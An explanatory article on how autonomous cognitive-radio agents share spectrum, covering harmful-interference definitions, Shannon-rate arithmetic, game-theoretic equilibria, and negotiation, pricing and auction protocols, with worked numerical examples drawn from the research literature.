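# How autonomous radio agents negotiate and cooperate to share spectrum without interfering with one another

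## What is being shared, and what counts as harmful interference?

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies, from about 3 kHz to 300 GHz, used for mobile calls, Wi-Fi, broadcasting, radar, satellite links and air traffic control. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area at the same time can interfere with each other, so governments control access. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allocates frequencies to companies and local governments, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration does so for federal users such as the military. Access usually requires a licence, which gives one holder or one kind of service a band of frequencies over a stated area, often for years. A few bands, including those that Wi-Fi uses, need no licence.

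A licence keeps others out even when its holder isn't transmitting. How much spectrum this leaves idle depends heavily on where it is measured. For *Spectrum Usage Monitoring and Airtime Utilization*, Raouf, Sun and Poletti put a receiver on an office roof in suburban Louisville, Colorado, and recorded the frequencies from 3.1 to 3.7 GHz over 26 weeks of 2024. They divided the range into 5 MHz channels and counted a channel as occupied in any second when a signal in it rose above the level at which a Wi-Fi device would hold back from transmitting. On average, the channels were occupied 8% of the time. Traffic was steady from 3.1 to 3.18 GHz, but the frequencies from there to 3.4 GHz were nearly empty.

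Spectrum measurements from a single roof are a poor guide to use across a country. Gandotra, Sun and colleagues (2026) monitored 450 MHz of mid-band spectrum in June 2025 for *Automated Spectrum Sensing and Analysis Framework*, a later survey from the same laboratory, the cable industry's CableLabs. In downtown Anchorage and Washington, DC, the spectrum was busy almost 100% of the time. On three university campuses in Kentucky, Indiana and Ohio, one 40 MHz stretch was busy around the clock and the rest was silent all month.

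Some gaps are far shorter than a month. Radars and radionavigation beacons transmit only about 1% of the time, according to government figures in *From Open RAN to Open Spectrum* (2026), which proposes running such services and mobile networks on shared equipment. Another network could in principle use the other 99%, but some radars have fixed schedules that cannot be adjusted. For those, the proposal uses separate frequencies or locations instead.

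Silence is also weak evidence that a band is unused, because some bands are kept quiet to protect receivers. Raouf and colleagues suspect that some of the quiet they measured from their roof was due to a protected federal zone about 13 miles away, near which the rules forbid some commercial transmitters. They say that one monitor cannot establish that a channel is safe to share.

Spectrum sharing lets other radios use such gaps on condition that they do not disturb the licence holder. The licence holder is then called the primary user (or "incumbent" in some sources), and a radio or network that enters on that condition is a secondary user. Under US rules, secondary users may not cause harmful interference to primary users and must accept it from them, while unlicensed devices must accept it from everybody, according to CommLawBlog's legal guide *Finding the Harm in Harmful Interference*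 (2009). The same rule for secondary users applies to amateur radio stations in the bands where they are secondary, according to *Frequency sharing requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The US 3.5 GHz band has three tiers, and the rules protect the middle tier of licensees from the general users below them, according to the eCFR. Engineers use "secondary" more loosely. *Utilization and fairness in spectrum assignment for opportunistic spectrum access* (Peng, Zheng and Zhao, 2006) applies the word to any unlicensed device that borrows a primary user's spectrum, and most research on negotiating radios does the same.

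### Radios that sense and adapt

A radio with fixed circuits cannot use a gap in the spectrum that lasts only from eight in the evening to eight the next morning. In the late 1990s the engineer Joseph Mitola proposed cognitive radio, which senses which frequencies are in use around it and adapts its transmissions to fit. He set out the idea in a 1999 article with Gerald Maguire. Cognitive radio builds on software-defined radio, in which a program rather than wiring sets the frequency, power and form of the signal. Mitola's doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Radio* (2000), described the design as an agent architecture.

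An agent is the software that senses, decides and negotiates for one radio or one network. Designers choose whom it serves. Mitola's later book, *Cognitive Radio Architecture*, makes it a proxy for the person using the radio and "not necessarily" for the network. *COMAS* (Mir, Merghem-Boulahia and Gaïti, 2010) puts one agent on every device. *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (Etkin, Parekh and Tse, 2007), whose results underlie much of the later theory, treats a transmitter and its receiver as the unit. In *Spectrum Sharing Between Wireless Networks* (Grokop and Tse, 2010), the unit is a whole network, whose links cooperate with one another and compete with the neighboring network. The choice of unit determines what there is to negotiate. If one agent controls ten access points, their conflicts become an internal scheduling problem.

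The design by Mir and colleagues shows roughly what such an agent contains. One part monitors nearby signals for gaps, and another ranks the gaps by how much data they could carry. A third receives the user's request for a certain amount of spectrum over a certain time. The agent itself keeps a record of its neighbours and negotiates with them. Each agent has only partial and imperfect knowledge of the network, which is the main reason agents exchange information.

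Agents can choose the channel, time, power and, to a degree, location of a transmission. A handset's location depends on its owner, but a network's agent can hand a user over to a nearer access point. Power and location are connected. In the model of Peng and colleagues, the area an access point covers grows with the square of its range, and a longer range also brings it into conflict with more neighbours.

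### When interference becomes harmful

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications, maintains a treaty called the Radio Regulations. The treaty, as summarised in ITU's *Radio Interference*, defines interference as the effect of unwanted energy on reception. Interference is harmful when it endangers radionavigation or another safety service, or when it "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" any other service operating within the rules.

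That definition sets no numerical limit. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) traces it to a 1947 conference in Atlantic City and finds that US regulators adopted the international wording with little or no deliberation. Critics have called it vague ever since, while defenders call it flexible. The treaty also defines two terms that come closer to what an agent needs. Permissible interference is interference that meets stated numerical criteria. Accepted interference is a higher level that two or more national administrations have agreed to tolerate, provided that it doesn't adversely affect other countries.

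Interference depends on the receiver as well as the transmitter, since a good receiver can reject an unwanted signal that would swamp a poor one. The FCC (2023) adopted principles that cover both. According to the law firm TLP's summary of the draft, the FCC also thinks nobody should expect zero risk of occasional degradation.

### From signal strength to data rate

A program cannot apply the words "seriously degrades". Engineers therefore work with the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR: the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, divided by the sum of the interference and the background noise there. Claude Shannon's formula turns it into the highest data rate that a channel can support:

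rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + SINR)

With bandwidth in hertz, the rate is in bits per second. Suppose the wanted signal arrives on a 10 MHz channel with 15 times the power of the noise. Without interference, the SINR is 15, log₂(1 + 15) is 4, and the channel can carry 40 Mbit/s. If a neighbour transmits on the same channel and its signal arrives with 4 times the power of the noise, the SINR drops to 15/(4 + 1) = 3, log₂(1 + 3) is 2, and the rate halves to 20 Mbit/s. Suppose the neighbour suffers equally. If the two instead split the channel and each puts all its power into its own 5 MHz, the noise in each half is half as strong, the SINR rises to 30, and each gets about 24.8 Mbit/s. Agreeing to split the channel therefore gains each agent about 4.8 Mbit/s.

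More power is a weak substitute for more spectrum because the data rate grows only logarithmically with signal power. In the undisturbed 10 MHz channel, doubling the signal power raises the rate from 40 to about 50 Mbit/s, while doubling the bandwidth at the original power raises it to about 62 Mbit/s.

The formula also leads to a working definition of harmful interference, which is interference that pushes a receiver below the quality it needs or is entitled to. A video link that needs 30 Mbit/s from the 10 MHz channel needs an SINR of at least 7, so the neighbour above, which lowers it to 3, causes harmful interference. A weaker neighbour whose signal is only as strong as the noise at the receiver leaves the SINR at 7.5, which is enough for the link.

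Etkin and colleagues use a more general version, in which each system may spread its power unevenly over a band of width W:

Rᵢ = ∫₀ᵂ log₂( 1 + cᵢᵢ pᵢ(f) / (N₀ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼᵢ pⱼ(f)) ) df

Here pᵢ(f) is the power that system i puts at frequency f, cᵢᵢ is the share of that power that reaches its own receiver, cⱼᵢ is the share of system j's power that reaches the same receiver, and N₀ is the noise. The sharing problem comes from the denominator, which includes the other systems' power choices. The formula assumes that a receiver treats other systems' signals as noise. A more sophisticated receiver could decode some of them and subtract them, but Etkin and colleagues judge that complexity, delay and uncertain measurements often rule this out.

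### Protecting the primary user, sharing with the rest

A secondary user must not cause harmful interference to the primary user, and only the primary user can relax this condition, for instance by leasing out its spectrum. Interference between secondary users has no such fixed limit, and they can negotiate how much to accept from one another.

Peng and colleagues' model follows this order. Each primary user has a protected circle around it, and a secondary user may transmit on the primary user's channel only if its own interference range does not extend into that circle. For example, if a television station's protected radius is 50 km and an access point is 53 km away, the access point's interference range on that channel can be at most 3 km. If the access point cannot reduce its power enough, it cannot use the channel. The secondary users divide the channels among themselves only after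 each has a list of the channels it can use and its maximum power on each.

The calculation requires the primary user's position. This is hard to find by listening, because a secondary user can detect the station's signal only within the station's range. Peng and colleagues call this an open problem and assume that the position comes from another source, such as a database.

### The conflict graph

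The remaining problem can be drawn as a conflict graph, with a dot for each secondary user and a line between any two that would interfere on the same channel. Suppose four access points, A, B, C and D, share three channels. A, B and C are close together, so lines join all three. D is farther away and has a line only to C. When all three channels are free, assigning them is easy. A takes channel 1, B takes 2, C takes 3, and D can reuse 1 because no line joins it to A.

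Now a primary user near C and D occupies channel 3, so those two may use only 1 and 2. If the access points choose in alphabetical order and each takes the lowest free channel, A gets 1, B gets 2 and C gets nothing. All four could have a channel if A moved to 3, C took 1 and D took 2. Channel 3 works as well for A as any other, but A can't determine that moving would help unless C can send it that information.

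In real networks, two secondary users may conflict on one channel and not on another, because the primary user's presence sets different power limits on different channels. Peng and colleagues therefore draw a separate set of lines in the graph for each channel. They show that finding the best assignment is a variant of graph colouring, the problem of colouring dots so that no two joined dots match, and that it is NP-hard. No known method finds the best answer for every network without the computing time growing explosively as the network grows. Four users choosing one of three channels each have 81 possible assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly, but forty users choosing from ten channels have 10⁴⁰. Peng and colleagues use approximations instead, and in their simulations devices that negotiated only with neighbours did about as well as a central server with information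 about the whole network.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the graph simplifies interference, since a line is either present or absent while interference varies in degree. The video link above needs an SINR of 7. With one weak neighbour its SINR is 7.5, which is enough, but a second such neighbour lowers it to 5, even though neither neighbour alone would be given a line in the graph.

### Coordinating, bargaining and cooperating

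The terms for describing what agents do next come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is Pareto efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. A set of choices can have either property without the other.

Suppose two pairs of radios can use two empty channels of equal width, and sharing a channel would hurt both pairs. Either way of putting them on separate channels is a Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficient, and neither pair cares which channel it gets. They only need to avoid picking the same one, which is a coordination problem. A convention would solve it, and Etkin and colleagues suggest that a common standard or a regulator's order could provide one.

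If one channel is twice as wide as the other, both pairs still prefer separate channels to a collision, but each wants the wider channel. They have to bargain, and might agree to take turns.

Cooperation requires more of an agent, because it has to pass up a gain it could take. The two neighbours who split a channel get 24.8 Mbit/s each. Either could get about 27.4 by moving some of its power into the other's half, which would cut the other to about 15.5. If both spread their power evenly over the whole channel, they are back at 20 each. The split is better for both than that, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, so they need some other reason to keep to it. Etkin and colleagues consider it realistic to assume cooperation where one owner designed both systems or both comply with the same standard, but not between competitors under loose rules.

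Much of this theory comes from unlicensed bands, where all users have equal rights and there is no primary user to protect. Secondary users also have equal rights among themselves, so the results carry over once the primary user's protection is added as a fixed constraint, which removes some channels from each agent's list and caps its power on the others. However, a result that assumes every system can use the whole band applies only to the channels open to all of them, and their lists can differ from one street to the next. Interference also adds up at the primary user's receiver. The distance rule of Peng and colleagues is applied to each secondary user separately, so several that each pass could together cause harm. The power caps therefore need a margin that grows with the number of sharers.

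## What happens when each agent looks after only itself?

Two neighbours who split a channel can each gain by spilling into the other's half, so if nothing enforces the split, both end up using the whole channel. Etkin and colleagues analyse this as a game in which any number of systems share a band of width W. System i has a power budget Pᵢ and chooses only how to divide it over the band. All the systems choose simultaneously and only once, so none can react to another's choice. Each knows every budget and every gain (the share of a transmitter's power that reaches a given receiver). Each maximises its own data rate and treats the others' signals as noise.

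The theory for unlicensed bands, including this one-shot game, also applies to secondary users on frequencies open to all of them, as long as power caps protect the primary user.

### Why everyone spreads over the whole band

When a system adds a little power at some frequency, the data rate it gains is proportional to 1 / (noise + interference + its own power already there), all measured at its receiver. The system therefore gains by moving power from frequencies where that sum is high to frequencies where it is low, until the sum is the same everywhere it transmits. Engineers call this water-filling because the power settles like water poured over uneven ground, with noise and interference as the ground.

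When noise and channel gains are the same across the band and all the other systems spread their power evenly, a system faces the same noise and interference at every frequency. Its best reply is to spread its power evenly too. This full-spread outcome is always a Nash equilibrium under these band conditions, meaning that no system can do better by changing alone.

Etkin and colleagues prove that it is the only equilibrium if the cross gains into each receiver, relative to that receiver's own gain, sum to less than 1:

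Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼᵢ / cᵢᵢ < 1, for every system i

Two systems with direct gains of 1 and cross gains of 1/4, starting on separate halves of the band, show why. System 1 water-fills and moves 37.5% of its power into system 2's half. System 2's best reply is to move 46.9% of its power into system 1's half, and system 1 then goes to 49.2%. Each step cuts the distance from an even 50% split to a quarter of its previous value. With more systems, a round of best replies multiplies any departure from even spreading by at most the largest of the sums in the condition. If that sum is below 1, no other arrangement can be an equilibrium. Randomising doesn't help, since a system always does better by using the average of the power allocations it would have picked from.

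When the sums exceed 1, selfish agents may never settle. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) gives an example with three pairs of radios in a triangle and two frequencies, the second noisier than the first. Each receiver picks up one neighbour's signal twice as strongly as its own transmitter's. Pair 1 takes the first frequency, which pushes pair 2 to the second. Pair 3 then does better on the first, which pushes pair 1 to the second, and so on without end. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each pair puts two thirds of its power on the first frequency, but the radios don't reach it by reacting to one another.

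### What selfishness costs

Etkin and colleagues use the same two systems to measure the loss. The bandwidth and the noise are both 1, and each system has power P. The rates, in bits per second per hertz (bits/s/Hz), are:

full spread: log₂( 1 + P / (1 + P/4) )

split in half: ½ log₂( 1 + 2P )

The 2P appears because each system concentrates its power in half the band.

| Power of each system | Full spread (bits/s/Hz each) | Split in half (bits/s/Hz each) |
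|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.32 | 5.48 |

At power 1, the neighbour's signal arrives with a quarter of the strength of the noise. Giving up half the band to avoid it would not help, so there is nothing to negotiate. At power 100, the interference is 25 times the noise. When both systems spread and raise their power, the interference rises too, so the SINR can never exceed 4 and the full-spread rate stays below log₂ 5, or about 2.32. The rate from splitting keeps rising by about half a bit with each doubling of power, so the loss from selfishness grows without limit, though slowly. Splitting gives 1.7 times the selfish rate at power 100 and 2.4 times at power 1,000. With cross gains as large as the direct gains, Grokop and Tse put the factor at about 5 when the signal is 1,000 times the noise.

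The point at which splitting starts to pay depends on the cross gain. Laufer, Leshem and Messer, in *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks*, worked it out for telephone lines, where signals leak between neighbouring copper wires and the mathematics is the same. In the units of the table, with a cross gain h below 1/2, splitting wins when

P > (1 − 2h) / (2h²)

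For h = 1/4, splitting the band is better above a power of 4. For h = 1/10, the threshold is 40, where the interference is four times the noise. From h = 1/2 upwards, splitting is better at any power. Laufer and colleagues use this threshold in a rule that two modems can follow on their own. The modems water-fill below it, and above it each keeps to a half of the band agreed in advance.

An agreement to keep to separate halves of the band is hard to sustain, because each system gains by breaking it. At power 10, a system that water-fills while its neighbour stays in its half gets 2.46 instead of 2.20, and the neighbour drops to 1.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. A promise doesn't change that in a game played once, but repeated play can, because a neighbour can punish a breach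 later.

The systems can also strike bargains other than splitting the band in half. *Optimal Spectrum Management in Multiuser Interference Channels* (Zhao and Pottie, 2011) shows that for two symmetric systems the highest total rate always comes from some mixture, with one part of the band shared and the other divided. In this example the mixture beats both sharing the whole band and dividing all of it only at powers between about 3.5 and 4.6, and by less than half a percent, so the better of those two simple arrangements always gives nearly the highest total rate.

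### Unequal neighbours

Real neighbours are rarely symmetric. Etkin and colleagues consider a case where system 1 has power 10, system 2 has power 1 and both cross gains are 1.1, roughly like a Wi-Fi network next to a Bluetooth device. If both spread their power over the whole band, system 1 would get a rate of 2.53 and system 2 only 0.12. Splitting the band in half would raise system 2 to 0.79 but cut system 1 to 2.20, so system 1 would refuse. Giving system 1 about 62% of the band would keep its rate at 2.54 and still raise system 2 to 0.71.

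If only the cross gains change, so that system 1's signal reaches system 2's receiver at 0.5 and system 2's reaches system 1's receiver at 10, full spread gives 0.93 and 0.22. An even split is better for both. The weak system does better here because it can interfere more with the other system.

The rates that agents get by acting selfishly are the least each would accept in a negotiation. Leshem and Zehavi use these rates as the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if negotiation fails. The Nash bargaining solution measures each agent's gain relative to that point.

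The problem remains even when agents have equal legal rights to the spectrum. *Co-primary inter-operator spectrum sharing over a limited spectrum pool using repeated games* (2015) models two such mobile operators sharing a pool of two blocks of spectrum inside a hall 50 metres square. In a one-shot game, the equilibrium is again for both operators to use both blocks all the time. In the simulations, a coordination protocol improved on this equilibrium even when the two operators had equal average traffic.

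Selfishness is nearly harmless when interference is very weak. *Distributed Power Control for Equal-Priority NGSO Mega-Constellation Coexistence* (2026) studies two satellite operators that each divide a power budget among their own links. As interference between the constellations goes to zero, changes in each operator's payoff approach changes in a shared function, so the operators' selfish adjustments no longer conflict. However, each operator maximises a weighted total, with no minimum rate for any link.

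### When separate frequencies are always better

An agent would like to know whether to seek separate frequencies without first solving the whole problem. Etkin and colleagues give a test for any two systems i and j:

cᵢⱼ cⱼᵢ > cᵢᵢ cⱼⱼ

If the product of the cross gains exceeds the product of the direct gains, every Pareto efficient division of the spectrum puts the two agents on separate frequencies, regardless of power and noise. One cross gain can be small if the other is large enough. For example, cross gains of 0.5 and 10 meet the condition when both direct gains are 1.

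The test is sufficient but not necessary. In the symmetric example the product of the cross gains is only 1/16, yet splitting the band is better at any power above 4. Zhao and Pottie later found a test that covers many of the cases this one misses. If both cross gains, each divided by the receiver's own gain, are at least 1/2, then moving the two systems to separate frequencies, with each taking a share of the band in proportion to its power, leaves neither them nor any other system in the band worse off. A pair with relative cross gains of 0.6 and 0.6 passes only this test, while a pair with 30 and 0.05 passes only the one from Etkin and colleagues. Two agents can apply either test by exchanging just a few measured gains.

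These tests identify efficient arrangements, but full spread remains an equilibrium at any level of interference. Strong interference makes that equilibrium unstable. In the proof by Etkin and colleagues, one system shifts a little power towards one half of the band, and the other's best reply is to shift power towards the other half. If the product test holds, the shift grows with each exchange, and both systems end up with higher rates than under full spread. Two systems that interfere strongly can therefore move towards separate halves of the band without any agreement, as long as they react in turn. When interference is weaker, they return to full spread, even in the range where splitting the band would be much better for both.

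### Receivers that can do more

The ceiling of 2.32 bits/s/Hz depends on receivers treating other signals as noise. Berry and Tse (2010), in *Shannon Meets Nash on the Interference Channel*, drop that restriction and let each of two systems use any method of encoding and decoding. They begin with a simplified channel, where a signal is a stack of bits with the strongest on top. Noise erases the bottom bits, and overlapping signals affect each other only where they arrive at the same level. On that channel, at least one selfish equilibrium always reaches the highest total rate that cooperation could achieve.

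For the ordinary noisy channel, Berry and Tse locate the set of equilibria to within 1 bit/s/Hz. That margin is small compared with the rate of 5.48 in the last row of the table, but larger than the entire rate in the first row. Good and bad equilibria can also coexist, so agents would still have to settle on the same one. As Zhao and Pottie point out, a receiver often needs to know a neighbour's code to decode its signal. Competing systems may have no way of learning that code.

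### When whole networks compete

Grokop and Tse keep the simple receivers but treat each network as an agent. Two networks, each with many transmitter-receiver pairs scattered at random, share a band. In every time slot, a network lets each of its pairs transmit with some probability, and that probability is its only choice. A probability of 1 corresponds to full spread. Each network tries to maximize the average rate of its own pairs.

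The outcome depends on how fast signals fade. Received power falls with distance d as 1/dᵅ, where the path-loss exponent α is 2 in empty space and usually higher among buildings and walls.

If α is between 2 and 4, each network gains by transmitting somewhat more than its rival, so they escalate until the sparser network has all its pairs transmitting at once. The denser network does the same unless it is dense enough to stop earlier, at about 2/(α − 2) times as many transmissions as the sparser one. (The paper's abstract reverses these two roles, but the theorem and its proof have the denser network holding back.) The loss compared with cooperation grows without limit as the networks get denser. At α = 3, having four times as many pairs within range of one another about doubles the loss.

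If α is above 4, each network gains by transmitting somewhat less than its rival. Signals then fade so quickly with distance that a transmission gets a very clean channel if no interferer is in range and almost nothing if one is close by, so a network that holds back a little can profit from the moments when its rival happens to be quiet. With enough pairs within range of one another, both networks settle at the same moderate level of transmission, and the loss is a fixed factor that doesn't grow with further crowding.

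By Grokop and Tse's formulas, two cooperating networks get about 2.3 times the throughput of two selfish ones when α is 5, and about twice when α is 6, so their description of this equilibrium as near-cooperative is generous. At α = 6, the selfish networks together run about 1.8 simultaneous transmissions in a circle whose radius is the transmission range, while cooperating networks would run 0.4.

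Simulations with 400 transmitters in one network and 200 in the other agreed with the theory. Each network repeatedly tried a slightly higher and a slightly lower transmission probability and kept whichever gave more throughput. At α = 2.5 both networks ended up transmitting constantly, at 3.5 one held back, and at 4.5 both did. In a second set of simulations, a pair stayed silent if it would disturb a receiver with higher priority, and each network chose how cautious its pairs were. In that set, both networks were already holding back at α = 3.5.

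The difference from the game of Etkin and colleagues arises mostly because a network that schedules more transmissions also disturbs its own receivers, whereas a single pair that spreads its power more widely never interferes with itself. Two fixed pairs also face steady interference, with no quiet moments to use. Grokop and Tse leave out background noise as well, so their result doesn't cover the low-power cases in which spreading was the better choice anyway. An agent that runs a network among thick walls therefore has less to lose if negotiation fails than one that serves a single strong link in the open.

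## What messages do agents exchange to reach an agreement?

Two agents that would both gain from splitting a band still have to agree on who takes which half. Most protocols for this rely on a control channel, a link reserved for coordination messages, and these protocols stop working if that link fails. Depending on the protocol, an agent can ask for offers, share its estimates of which channels are free, announce how much interference harms it, or bid in an auction.

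### Asking for offers

In 1980 R. G. Smith published the contract net, a protocol for computers that work on a problem together. One computer announces a task, others offer to do it, and the announcer picks an offer. In Mir and colleagues' version, a secondary user's agent announces that it needs spectrum, and the agents of nearby primary users reply with offers. The announcement, a call for proposals, contains the sender's identity, how much spectrum it wants and for how long, and a deadline for replies.

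Suppose a laptop needs 3.75 MHz for a ten-minute video call. Its agent sends a call for proposals to the three primary users in range, with a two-second deadline. The first primary user is using its own channel, so its agent stores the call and doesn't reply. The second offers its channel for ten minutes at 6 credits, and the third does the same at 5. The laptop's agent rates each offer by multiplying spectrum by time and dividing by the price, which gives 6.25 for the second and 7.5 for the third. It accepts the third offer and rejects the second. The third primary user's agent then stops considering other calls. After ten minutes, the laptop stops transmitting and pays, and the third primary user can offer the channel again. Apart from the payment, the deal took seven messages: three calls, two offers, an acceptance and a rejection.

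If the first primary user finishes its own transmission before the two-second deadline, its agent can still answer the stored call with an offer. In simulations by Mir and colleagues, 10 to 20% of agreements came about this way. Until the rejection arrives, the second primary user must either hold its channel for a user that may not take it or offer the channel to two users and risk being unable to honor both offers.

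The protocol specifies who sends what and when, but it doesn't determine the price. A primary user's agent rates a deal by the price divided by spectrum and time, and a secondary user's agent uses the inverse, so any price change that raises one rating lowers the other. Mir and colleagues describe their agents as unselfish and give no rule for setting the price.

The simulation placed up to 50 primary and 50 secondary users at random in a changing network and ran for 90 simulated minutes, with results averaged over ten runs. Primary users needed their spectrum about 40% of the time. When primary users were scarcest, secondary users reached 20 to 55% of the utility they would have had if every request had succeeded in full. This rose to as much as 80% when primary users were most plentiful. An agreement took four messages early on and about eight later, when there were more primary users to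 ask.

Mir and colleagues also ran three other designs in the same simulator. The contract net gave secondary users more utility than any of them. A design in which primary users held out for the highest offer needed the most messages. A central server needed about as many as the contract net, and local bargaining, in which neighbours form small groups to trade channels, needed slightly fewer. However, the simulated network had no noise, and an agreement counted as successful if the secondary user got its spectrum for the whole time it had requested. The figures therefore measure how well the protocol matches buyers with sellers, not whether two buyers with deals from different sellers could transmit side by side without interfering.

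### Deciding when to stop talking

Often there is no primary user's agent to answer, so secondary users have to judge for themselves which channels will stay free. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2008) analyse a case with two secondary users and two channels in *A Negotiation Game for Multichannel Access in Cognitive Radio Networks*. Each agent has its own estimate of the probability that the primary user will stay off each channel for the whole coming period. The estimates are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both agents choose the same channel, they collide and neither gets any data through.

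Suppose agent A values channel 1 at 0.9 and channel 2 at 0.6, while agent B values them at 0.8 and 0.2. Both prefer channel 1, but the best arrangement gives channel 1 to B and channel 2 to A, for a total of 1.4 compared with 1.1 the other way round. To find it, the agents have to know how much each of them values both channels.

The two agents negotiate in rounds. In the first round, each announces its best channel and its estimate for that channel, and in the second round it does the same for its second-best. Both agents then have all four estimates, so each can compute the same best arrangement without a central controller. However, each round takes a fraction β of the period, which leaves less time for transmitting data.

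Without messages, each agent does best to choose the channel more likely to be free. That channel is free with an average probability of 2/3, and the agents choose different channels half the time, so each can expect 1/3 of a full period's data. One round of messages raises this share to 0.46, before subtracting the time the round takes. Half the time, the agents learn that they prefer different channels, and each uses its favourite. Otherwise, each follows a rule that Liu and colleagues chose in advance: keep to the favourite if its probability of being free is more than 0.62 higher than the other channel's, and toss a coin if not. Two rounds raise the expected share to 37/60, or about 0.62.

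Allowing for the time spent, each agent's expected share is:

no rounds: 0.33

one round: 0.46 × (1 − β)

two rounds: 0.62 × (1 − 2β)

Two rounds are therefore best when a round takes less than 20% of the period, and one round is best between 20 and 28%. Above 28%, the agents should transmit without exchanging messages first. Liu and colleagues give lower averages, 0.17 for no rounds and 0.40 for one, and conclude that exchanging messages is worthwhile until a round takes about 68% of the period. Those two averages leave out a factor of two.

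The agents in this model fix the number of rounds before they start. Liu and colleagues leave open whether agents should instead decide after each round if they will go on, which would help even in this small case. If the first round shows that the agents want different channels, a second round can't change anything, and both know to stop because they have heard the same two announcements. When a round takes 10% of the period, stopping early raises each agent's expected share from 0.49 to 0.53.

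A better rule for clashes would help more. After one round, the agent with the higher estimate could take the contested channel and the other could take its second choice. They would never collide, and each would expect 0.60, so a second round would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 3% of the period. Even a fixed rule that one agent always takes channel 1 and the other channel 2 gives 0.50 without any messages. In this model, most of the gain from exchanging messages thus comes from avoiding collisions, and only a little from learning each other's exact estimates.

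Assuming independent estimates probably understates the need for some coordination, because two neighbours listening to the same primary user will tend to agree about which channel is better. If they agreed completely and had no convention, they would always choose the same channel and collide.

### Announcing what interference costs

In the game of Liu and colleagues, two users of one channel destroy each other's signals. Interference is usually only partial, though, and an agent can often lower its power instead of leaving the channel. *Distributed Interference Compensation for Wireless Networks* (Huang, Berry and Honig, 2006) presents a protocol for this in which agents exchange prices. Pairs of transmitters and receivers all use one band, and each pair has a utility u that rises with its SINR. The goal is to maximize total utility. Without messages, every transmitter uses full power,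 since more power always helps its own receiver and has no drawback for the pair.

In their protocol, called asynchronous distributed pricing, each agent announces a price for the interference that its receiver suffers:

πᵢ = −∂uᵢ/∂Iᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the interference at receiver i, so πᵢ is how much utility pair i would gain from a small reduction in it, per unit of interference removed. Each agent then chooses the power pᵢ that maximises its own utility minus the cost it imposes on the others:

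uᵢ(SINRᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ cᵢⱼ

As before, cᵢⱼ is the share of transmitter i's power that reaches receiver j. Agents repeatedly recompute their prices and powers, at any time and in any order. The charge needn't be money, because the agents are designed to follow the rule. In a version for several channels, each agent announces one price per channel and divides its power among the channels.

The prices can remove the incentive to break a split. Take the two systems from the selfish game, with cross gains of 1/4, each using power 100 in its own half of the band. Without prices, system 1 gains by spilling over, because a little extra power adds 0.028 bits/s/Hz per unit in its neighbour's half and only 0.007 in its own. But system 2's receiver would lose 1.44 bits/s/Hz per unit of interference, and a quarter of system 1's power reaches it. System 1 is therefore charged 0.36 per unit of power, about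 13 times its gain, so it stays in its own half.

Exchanging prices moves the two systems towards opposite halves of the band, even if they start by spreading their power almost evenly. A small shift by one leads the other to shift the opposite way, and the shifts grow with each exchange. Selfish agents at this power would return to spreading evenly.

The guarantees Huang and colleagues prove depend on how quickly extra SINR loses its value to a user, which they measure by −γu″(γ)/u′(γ), where γ is the SINR and u is the user's utility. If this number lies between 1 and 2, agents respond to a rise in one agent's power by raising their own. Under a mild extra condition, any number of such agents sharing one band will reach the highest possible total utility from any starting point. The same guarantee holds when utility is the logarithm of the SINR, for which the number is exactly 1.

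For the data rate, which most users care about, the number is always below 1. The proof then covers only two agents and at most two channels, and prices and powers may stop changing at any of several points. Two agents that start from either of two extreme settings move steadily to such a point, but it may not be the best one. Suppose the two systems with power 100 share a single channel that they can't divide. If both start at full power, the prices are too low to make either reduce its power, and their rates total 4.6 bits/s/Hz. If one were silent, the other would get 6.7 bits/s/Hz.

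Each agent measures its own SINR and signal strength, and estimates how strongly it disturbs each other receiver from short beacon signals that the receivers send. With ten pairs, each agent needs only ten of the network's hundred gains. In earlier simulations, Huang and colleagues found that agents lost little by sending prices only to the transmitters that disturbed them most. In a simulated network of ten pairs in a 10-metre square, with logarithmic utilities, the prices and powers settled about ten times faster than with a standard method that adjusts power in small steps.

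The protocol depends on agents reporting their prices truthfully. An agent that could name any price would choose one high enough to push every other transmitter down to its lowest power. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that agents cooperate, and suggest that manufacturers might build the pricing rule into handsets so that users can't easily change it. *Spectrum Sharing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Wang, Krunz and Cui, 2007) applies distributed pricing to cognitive radios that choose both power and channel, using a price-based form of water-filling.

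### Auctions in which a channel has several winners

Agents can also make real payments. Huang, Berry and Honig (2006), in *Auction-Based Spectrum Sharing*, studied auctions among users who must keep their total interference at a measurement point below a limit. Such a limit would suit a primary user's receiver. One of their auctions charges users for power, which maximises total utility when the band is wide enough and all the receivers are in one place.

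Auctions are harder when receivers are spread over a city, because two agents far enough apart can both win the same channel. Suppose three agents in a row bid for one channel, and the middle one conflicts with both outer ones, which don't conflict with each other. The outer agents bid 5 and 6, and the middle one bids 8. Selling to the highest bidder creates a value of 8, while selling to the two outer agents creates a value of 11. Finding the best set of winners takes too much computation in large networks, for the same reason that assigning channels does.

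Setting the price is also harder. In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, which gives bidders no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. Here that rule would charge 8 to agents that bid 5 and 6. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction solves this by charging each winner for the loss it causes the others. Without the agent that bid 5, the best result would be 8 for the middle agent. With it, the others get 6, so it pays the difference, 2. Likewise, the agent that bid 6 pays 3. Both still have reason to bid honestly, but whoever calculates the prices must know which agents conflict and what everyone bid.

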